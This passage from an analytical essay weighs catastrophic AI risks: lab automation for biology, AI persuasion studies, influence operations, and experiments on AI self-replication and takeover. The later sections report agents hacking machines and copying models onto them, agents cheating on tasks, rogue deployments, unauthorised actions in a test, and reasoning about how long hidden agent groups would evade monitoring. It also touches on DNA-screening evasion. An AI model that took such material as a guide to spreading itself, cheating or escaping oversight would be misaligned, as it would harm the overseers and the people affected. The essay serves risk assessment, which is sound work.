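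A third test let models run experiments themselves. A group of 13 laboratories connected seven models to automated equipment at two sites. The models proposed mixtures, machines prepared and measured them, and the models then decided what to try next. The chemistry tasks were simple and harmless, such as mixing liquids to match a target colour. DeepTech reports that the models carried out 4,079 real experiments, usually with 12 rounds to reach a goal. On the hardest mixing task, none of 54 runs met the strict standard.

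GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on such problems in simulation but only 16.46 on the real equipment. Real measurements are noisy, and machines drift. When the equipment began to dispense slightly wrong amounts without warning, the models got back on target in 12 of 20 runs. In one run, Claude retested an old mixture, got a different result and concluded that something was wrong with the system. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the dispensing error began, and recovered only in the last round.

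These chemistry experiments were run without a scientist's help, so they are a better guide to an agent that runs a laboratory alone than to a chatbot that advises someone. They also show why success in a simulated laboratory is weak evidence. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to do several weeks of simulated work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The colour-mixing results suggest that any score from such a test would fall considerably on real equipment.

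### Newer models and more skilled users

Developers now rate their models as more dangerous than Active Site's result alone would suggest. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic does not think the model can replace rare expert talent, which it regards as the limiting factor for new weapons, but it is not certain. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences, as "High" for biological and chemical capability, one level below "Critical".

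These ratings don't contradict the trial. They apply to models a year newer than those it tested, and "a basic technical background" may mean more skill than most of Active Site's participants had. The ratings are also judgements about what a model could do, which companies make partly so that safeguards are in place before anyone has proof. Few outsiders can check the ratings, because the companies keep the most sensitive tests private.

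The limited outside evidence suggests steady improvement on some biology tests and none on others. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra about three percentage points better than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, slightly better on one other test and worse on two. Two experts in pandemic science also tried a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats, according to the system card that Turner quotes. Two people's impressions are limited evidence, but they match Anthropic's view that current models help more with known dangers than with new ones.

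Trained biologists can probably get more out of the same model than novices can. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 people with PhD-level training in biology planned difficult projects on paper. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available points, while those with only the internet averaged 37%. Graders found flaws in even the best plans and considered none fully workable. AI clearly helped the experts plan, but no one in the trial had to carry out a plan.

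Safeguards affect who can get this help. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Such safeguards have not always worked well. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models. Developers also cannot enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after releasing it.

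### Models that design proteins and genomes

Design models raise a different concern because they can produce designs that no expert has seen before. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These were the first working genomes that AI had designed in full.

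A success rate of about 5% was enough because the researchers could make many designs at once and see fairly quickly which ones killed bacteria. Trial and error can therefore work in biology when a quick, harmless test exists. The work still required an experienced team with a good laboratory, and it started from a very small, well-understood virus. The models' developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the initial training data. The study shows that AI can design a simple genome that works, but not that anyone could do the same for a virus that spreads among people, since there is no quick and safe way to test such a design.

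Making what a model designs usually requires ordering DNA from a company that produces it. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with known dangerous genes. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that this software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing and helped develop a fix. The updated software caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

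The test took place entirely on computers, and nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the redesigned versions would have been harmful. The episode resembles the repair of a software vulnerability, but defenders have an advantage here because a few suppliers can update their screening without waiting for millions of users to install anything. The repair protects only against orders placed with companies that use it, however, and better design models may require further repairs.

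Many design models are also freely available. Bengio and colleagues report that experts rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of the tools with that rating are fully open source. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Most of these tools are hard to use without training, so for now they probably help skilled groups more than novices.

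### Slow feedback and the people who can work with it

Time and materials limit how often anyone can retry in a laboratory. Suppose each attempt at a task takes two weeks. The 200 tries that made an attacker nearly certain to succeed in the earlier calculation would then take almost eight years. One year allows 26 tries, which give a 41% chance of at least one success at a 2% success rate. If a skilled person could raise that rate to 10% by discarding bad advice beforehand, the chance would be 94%.

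Even 41% is too high for a novice, because the attempts are not independent. A person who doesn't know why an attempt failed may repeat the same mistake for months. Several of Active Site's participants had the wrong pieces of DNA and didn't know why their attempts were failing, and a chatbot that had already given wrong advice was poor at diagnosing the problem.

Working scientists run into the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The survey may include too many frequent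 AI users, but that makes the laboratory bottleneck more striking.

Automated laboratories could weaken this protection. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. DeepTech reports that, in six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making protein and cut the cost by about 40%. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports a 79-fold improvement in the efficiency of a common laboratory procedure. In both cases a laboratory could measure how well the model's suggestions worked, so it did not matter that many of them failed.

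For now, this kind of automation is expensive and works for only some experiments. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that it mostly covers certain kinds of chemistry and becomes much harder when animals are involved. A criminal group would also have to build its own equipment or use somebody else's, and the owner could then see what it was doing. A government with a secret weapons programme would face neither problem, but it would need less help from a chatbot.

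If agents stay unreliable, AI advice would therefore most help people between novices and experts, such as a graduate student with two years of practice, who know enough to notice a wrong answer but not enough to do the whole project without help. Researchers have studied this group least, because they have tested novices in the laboratory and experts with written tasks. A trial that gave such people harmless laboratory tasks and the models of 2026 would show whether better advice and some practical skill achieve much more together than either does alone.

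## Experiments on AI persuasion directed by people

Persuasion does not require anything like the laboratory work that holds back biological projects. People choose the aim and the audience, and an AI model holds conversations that last a few minutes each. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how US campaigns give a chatbot approved material, tell it how to engage voters and let it hold thousands of text conversations a day. The conversations do not depend on one another, so if the chatbot handles one badly, the campaign usually loses only one voter.

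Some errors do more damage than others. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Nathan Rifkin, who co-runs a texting company for progressive campaigns, warns that people can lead chatbots to say horrific things in a candidate's voice. A covert operation has no public reputation to protect, so it can tolerate more of these mistakes.

People running a persuasion campaign can count replies, signatures and donations, but they need surveys to find out whether anyone changed their mind. They can therefore use an unreliable model for most of the campaign's work. The danger depends on how much the conversations affect people and how many people take part.

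### AI against skilled human persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute have run some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing leading AI models with unusually persuasive people, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 paid participants.

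In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Further points by which AI moved it |
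|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching did not significantly improve their results, although it let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

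The AI's lead came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Writing a lot quickly is a narrow ability that does not require an agent to stay on course for hours.

In September 2026, Hackenburg's group surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation long before an election would therefore change little, but one the day before might have nearly its full effect. Nobody has yet tested whether regular conversations would keep the effect from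 fading.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

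Donating a few pence and signing a petition are small acts, but they are closer to political behaviour than a rating on a scale is. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with AI averaged seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

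The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Fact-based arguments about the issue were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who did.

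This matters for judging extreme cases, because someone who wants to provoke unrest may have more use for existing sympathisers than for converts, and experiments that measure only opinions provide little evidence about getting sympathisers to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so these figures can't be extended to acts for which people could lose their jobs or their freedom.

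### Persuasion without accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), an earlier study by the same group, is still the largest. It tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

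Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Training a model to persuade could matter more. It raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. Persuasion at this level therefore does not require access to the strongest models, and safeguards on those models would not stop someone who used a small one.

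Instructing models to use facts and evidence in their arguments increased their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but made some of them less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

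The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The 2026 experiments with debaters also suggest this, because the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also rarely noticed the false claims. The share they heard had almost no correlation with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

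The kind of error that makes AI unreliable at other tasks interferes much less with persuasion. An invented fact can ruin a software patch or a biology experiment, but it barely makes a message less persuasive unless the listener checks it.

The explanation based on facts may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models. It made some of them slightly more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from about 17 percentage points to 13. Persuaders would have to test what works for each model, which is easy if they can afford surveys.

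#### Does personal information help?

In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving a participant toward its side (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). This means that when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than humans, and humans who received the information were no more persuasive than those who did not.

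Larger experiments found much less benefit from personalisation. In the 2025 study of 19 models, several kinds of personalisation added an average of only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Salvi's group told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument for the person may have mattered more than it does when a model can supply dozens of arguments. These results suggest that personal data is less important than fears of individually targeted propaganda imply.

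### Conversations about elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could change people's views on candidates, which may be firmer than their views on policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation raised support for the model's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes of conversation, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

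Lin's team ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, moved opinions by more than ten points. Most voters had probably thought about that measure far less than about Trump.

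According to Vargiu and Nai, political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. AI's effect looks several times larger, but the two are only roughly comparable because Lin's participants reported how they felt right after a conversation they had agreed to have. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also points out that they knew the AI would try to persuade them.

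Joshua Kalla's group at Yale University made a fairer comparison by showing real campaign material to similar participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than campaign videos. For both the chatbots and the videos, a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks.

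The same group's 2026 study, with 19,145 participants and seven newer models, reversed the first result. AI increased support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by about 20 percentage points, while a video increased it by 13.5. The newer chatbots wrote more than twice as many words per conversation as the older ones, which fits the finding that more text is more persuasive.

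### A public that can ignore the message

Kalla's group divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In experiments, researchers pay people to receive the message and then measure whether they accept it. Outside experiments, a voter can delete a text without reading it.

In a Wisconsin campaign, most voters texted by an AI assistant never started a conversation with it. Before a state Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used the assistant to text voters it considered undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000, or about 1%, replied. Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the texts contributed. The company Vector Political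 told NPR that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a similar ratio, and that a few people talked to its chatbot for hours.

If 1% of the people a campaign contacts talk to its AI, and each conversation has the full 12.9-point effect that AI had on paid participants, the average shift among everyone contacted is only 0.13 points. Those who reply may also be the people most interested in politics, whose votes are harder to change.

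Sceptics can also point to a study covered in Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026), which found that texts from campaigns have little effect on whether people vote. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the size of the audience matters more than the quality of the argument, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

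Rival campaigns can use AI too, and some of their effects would cancel out. A way of reaching voters can also become less effective over time. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that brings digital marketing to Democratic campaigns, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

#### Cost, companions and assistants

AI may still make persuasion cheaper. Using simulations, Chen and Kalla (2025) estimated that even the older models cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to engage, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If newer models are about one and a half times as persuasive and other costs stay the same, the range falls to roughly $32 to $49. These savings would help a small group with little money but would not give it a large audience. The same study found that traditional methods are much easier to scale up.

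Others expect personal relationships with chatbots to make a larger difference. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that AI systems with personal ties to their users could be much more effective at political advertising and could replace most of the people who do the work of persuasion. People choose to return to companion apps, often every day. But participants in the main experiments had only a short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the results can't show whether trust built over months would make a chatbot more persuasive.

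The most serious reply is that people already consult AI assistants, so nobody has to buy their attention. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and that chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, some voters asked ChatGPT whom to vote for, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

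If an assistant reached half of all adults and moved their views by two points, the average shift across the population would be one point. That is almost eight times the shift in the texting example, even though each conversation has less than a sixth of the effect. Those who control the assistant, or someone who secretly gains control of it, would be best placed to do this.

A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests how strong such influence could be. People used an assistant to choose an e-book. When the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade without restrictions, 61.2% picked a sponsored title, far more than when sponsored titles simply appeared among the options. The result may not carry over to votes, because most people care more about who governs them than about which e-book they get.

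There are also obstacles to steering an assistant. Journalists can repeatedly ask it the same questions and compare the answers, and users can switch to a competitor. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, found that suspicion of bias weakens a chatbot's influence. A subtle tilt would be harder to notice but would probably have less effect. Overall, the sceptics' argument is strong for campaign messages but much weaker for assistants that the public consults.

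### Influence operations that used AI

OpenAI regularly describes accounts it has banned for using ChatGPT in influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the operators usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models for different tasks.

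A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI took as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

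In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), such operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate log-ins, tidy up lists of usernames and polish their work reports. Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported on accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

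People directed these operations and used AI for writing and office work, so unreliable agents would hardly have hindered them. But mass-produced posts differ from the long conversations that were so persuasive in experiments, and the posts' measured reach was often small. One operation spread false claims about ChatGPT's user data. OpenAI rated it Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far operations spread. This means that the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond its original audience. Most of the operation's posts drew little or no visible engagement.

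OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes the attention some posts received mainly to factors other than AI, especially the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This supports the argument that exposure matters most.

These reports may miss operations that run an open-weight model on their own computers, because OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. The operations that investigators do find may also be the clumsier ones. Likes and shares measure attention rather than belief, so they don't show whether a widely shared post convinced anyone, and they don't capture persuasion in private conversations.

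In 2024, New Hampshire residents received automated calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to skip the state's Democratic primary. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the calls prompted the US Federal Communications Commission to make AI-generated voice calls illegal.

### From changed opinions to catastrophe

To contribute to a catastrophe, AI persuasion would have to set off something much larger than a change of opinion on college fees. There is little evidence on whether it could.

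A captured election is the scenario closest to what the experiments tested. If 1% of all voters switch from one of two candidates to the other, the margin changes by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race. But losing an election is normally reversible. The result would be catastrophic only if the winner then removed the courts, opponents and later elections that could end their rule, which takes much more than persuasion. None of these experiments measured a change in an election result or its consequences.

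Incitement to mass violence would require far fewer people. If an appeal reached 100 million people and moved one in a million to violence, 100 people would act. None of the experiments described here could detect an effect that small. Small average effects therefore don't rule out incitement, but they aren't evidence that AI would cause it either. Researchers couldn't ethically run a direct trial. They would also need to know what AI added, since people inclined to violence may have found similar appeals elsewhere.

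Recruiting accomplices for another attack is harder for an unreliable system. A biologist or power-plant engineer could supply skills that an AI system or a small criminal group lacks. But suitable people are rare, and one who refuses may call the police, whereas a voter who dislikes a text just deletes it. Recruitment may also take weeks of building trust, during which a single strange message could expose the plot. A human recruiter could draft messages with AI and catch its mistakes, but success would still depend heavily on the recruiter's judgement.

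Harmless field experiments could fill some of the gaps. A campaign could randomly choose which voters receive AI texts, then compare the two groups' turnout using public voting records and survey them to estimate changes in support. Researchers could also test whether months of conversation with the same chatbot lead people to make a more demanding commitment, such as volunteering every week. This would show whether AI's influence persists when acting on it takes sustained effort, though it would not measure willingness to commit violence.

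## Tests of whether AI can spread, improve itself or take control alone

In the pathways covered so far, a person chose the aim and could make up for much of the AI's unreliability. An AI system that replicated or took control on its own would not have that help. According to the earlier calculations, unreliable agents would mostly be unable to do either. The evidence from 2026 supports this for takeover but is less reassuring about replication, because a program that spreads between machines can keep spreading even if it fails on most of them.

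### What each pathway requires

To replicate without human help, an AI system has to obtain computing power, copy itself there, pay its running costs and survive attempts to remove it. A copy on a hijacked machine would avoid those costs. The difficulty also depends on the model. The largest models need data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down, so such a model would first have to copy its parameters to somewhere outside its developer's control. An open-weight model would not need this step because its parameters are already public.

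METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* describes a version of this danger in which rogue agents multiply and acquire resources. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. Even so, METR gave a specific test threshold for replication a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptation. One reason to agree is that if an agent can't carry out a long plan, making a thousand copies of it may not help.

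Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a standard argument that AI could take control. It concerns systems that have advanced abilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with goals its developers did not want might have reason to seek it. This would end in catastrophe only if the system's efforts grew until humanity permanently lost control, despite attempts to correct the problem.

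Unreliability mainly undermines the second property, the ability to make and carry out plans. A takeover would require a long plan, concealment until people could no longer stop it, coordination among many copies, and a way to hold power indefinitely afterwards. If people had a 2% chance of regaining control each month, the AI systems would stay in control for ten years only about 9% of the time. If the systems made frequent mistakes, people's monthly chance would probably be higher than 2%.

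### Spreading from machine to machine

The most direct recent test of replication is Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which examined whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in one experiment, which tested only the hardware, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but at less than half a token per second, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). At that rate, a page of text takes more than 20 minutes.

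The other experiment used a simulated network of eight machines. A program on one of them had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working AI model running on each. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

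The small models failed in the way the chain formula predicts, but Nolan reports that they could partly remedy this by leaving notes for later copies. The first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, while the best later generation reached 84%. The chain formula assumes that each attempt is independent, so it underestimates how often a system succeeds when its copies learn from earlier mistakes.

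Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's own software started the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. These conditions are good reasons not to treat the result as evidence that AI would spread on its own initiative or get past real security. They are less reassuring about misuse, because a malicious person could also start such a program and tell it to spread. The program would then act autonomously towards an aim chosen by a person, and its early steps would not depend on the AI.

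An earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), did require agents to break into vulnerable machines. They then had to install a working copy of an open-weight Qwen model and the software that let it act as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. From the previous generation, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none.

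Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to the first jump, because it installed copies of Qwen rather than of itself. A Qwen model would have to make the next jump, and the two that Air and colleagues tested succeeded in between 6% and 33% of attempts. The smaller one did better, which is a further sign that the largest models aren't the only ones to watch.

Even success rates this low would not necessarily stop an agent from spreading. The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before someone removes it. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself, and at 33% it needs about three. The rates would be lower on real networks, where many machines have no flaw that the agent can use, and these experiments do not measure how much lower. But an agent that fails on one machine can try another, so unreliability slows replication more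 than it blocks it.

### Why passing the parts is not enough

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more cautious approach by testing the parts of replication separately. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, covers obtaining resources, extracting a model's parameters from where they are stored, copying the model onto new computers and staying there for long periods. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, and AISI tested five leading models of the time on them.

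Those models could start up rented cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model parameters out past simple security. They struggled to pass companies' identity checks for customers and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers found that the models did not pose a credible threat of replication at that point, but were improving rapidly.

AISI designed the benchmark mainly to show when a model could not replicate, since a model that fails at a necessary part probably can't do the whole. AISI did not claim that a model that passed every part could replicate. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 necessary tasks would complete all of them only about 12% of the time. It would also have to make the parts work together while defenders tried to remove it. Some of the tests used simulated payment processors and cloud providers, and real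 ones may respond less predictably.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that RepliBench can also underestimate an AI system's ability to spread. AISI limited its conclusion to one route to replication, which requires every tested task. An AI system that runs on hijacked television boxes doesn't have to pass an identity check, so it could fail that part of RepliBench, one of the hardest, and still spread.

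Tests of ability also don't show whether an agent would copy itself without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this in which agents are given the ordinary job of keeping an AI service running as demand changes. In one version, an automated process periodically shuts down parts of the service to save resources. An agent with too much access might take the misaligned step of copying itself just to do a short task better, even if it has no wish to survive or other long-term aim.

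### What a spreading model could do

A replicating system also has to survive, and defenders have some advantages. Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more to make. The copies would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, so internet providers could notice the traffic and cut off infected customers. But defenders would have no central off switch, and the program could adapt to unfamiliar devices. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

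If nobody intervened and the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one device would become two million in about nine weeks. Criminals have already built a network of that size, called Kimwolf, with ordinary malicious software. According to Stanciuc, all of Kimwolf's devices together would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a tiny fraction of what a large AI data centre has, and slow connections between the devices would make it hard to use for a single large model.

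A program like this could disrupt services and be expensive to remove. But it could not run many copies of the strongest models, and running on people's televisions would give it no authority over them or their institutions. The prediction that replication is mostly ruled out still needs correcting, because small, unreliable models are already close to being able to spread in this simple way. Replication that leads to a catastrophe would need much better computers, a way to keep them, and a harmful use for them.

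### From a rogue agent to a takeover

An agent inside an AI company already runs on powerful computers, so it would not need to steal its own parameters or find a machine to run on. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

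This is stronger evidence about how a takeover could begin than about whether one could succeed. SuanNi reports in *Can AI Go Rogue?* that the deployments METR considered would fail under thorough investigation. Someone who finds a hidden group of agents on a company's own computers can shut the group down and then search for others.

The motive was also narrower than the one in Carlsmith's argument. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes it to training that rewards agents for convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it, is misaligned, but it may stop seeking more when the task ends. A takeover would require many agents to pursue compatible aims over months.

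#### One agent or thousands

Companies can run thousands of copies of an agent, which can make up for unreliability when one success is enough, as in searching for software flaws or vulnerable machines. Each copy is another try. The copies can also check one another's results, although copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

The more AI agents a conspiracy involves, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it by mistake. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance per month of making a mistake that exposes the whole group. A single agent would stay hidden for a year about 99% of the time. A thousand agents would stay hidden for a month only about 37% of the time, and for a year less than once in 100,000 attempts. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that someone is monitoring the agents. Without effective monitoring, even error-prone agents could stay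 hidden for a long time, so unreliability protects people only where they would notice the errors.

#### Short damage without lasting control

Agents can do harm long before they are able to hold power. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which AISI gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

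The agents could be contained because they still depended on computers that AISI controlled. The incident doesn't show that they could have kept running elsewhere, but they didn't need lasting control to reach outsiders. At the same rate, about 800 of 10,000 runs would include unauthorised actions, even if every run failed at its task. The test conditions were unusually permissive, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

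If AI agents stay unreliable, the world could therefore be fairly safe from takeover and still suffer frequent episodes of this kind. Whether one became catastrophic would depend more on what the agents could reach in the first hour than on how long they stayed free.

### Could AI research its way out of unreliability?

All of this assumes that agents stay unreliable. That could change if AI systems with strong narrow abilities became good enough at AI research to find ways of making agents reliable. Each improvement might then help with the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This would matter most for takeover, because small gains in the success rate per step can make a very long plan feasible.

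So far, agents have done poorly when they had to do AI research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI called InnovationEval. Two agents had to invent a method for post-training, the training a model receives after learning from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip.

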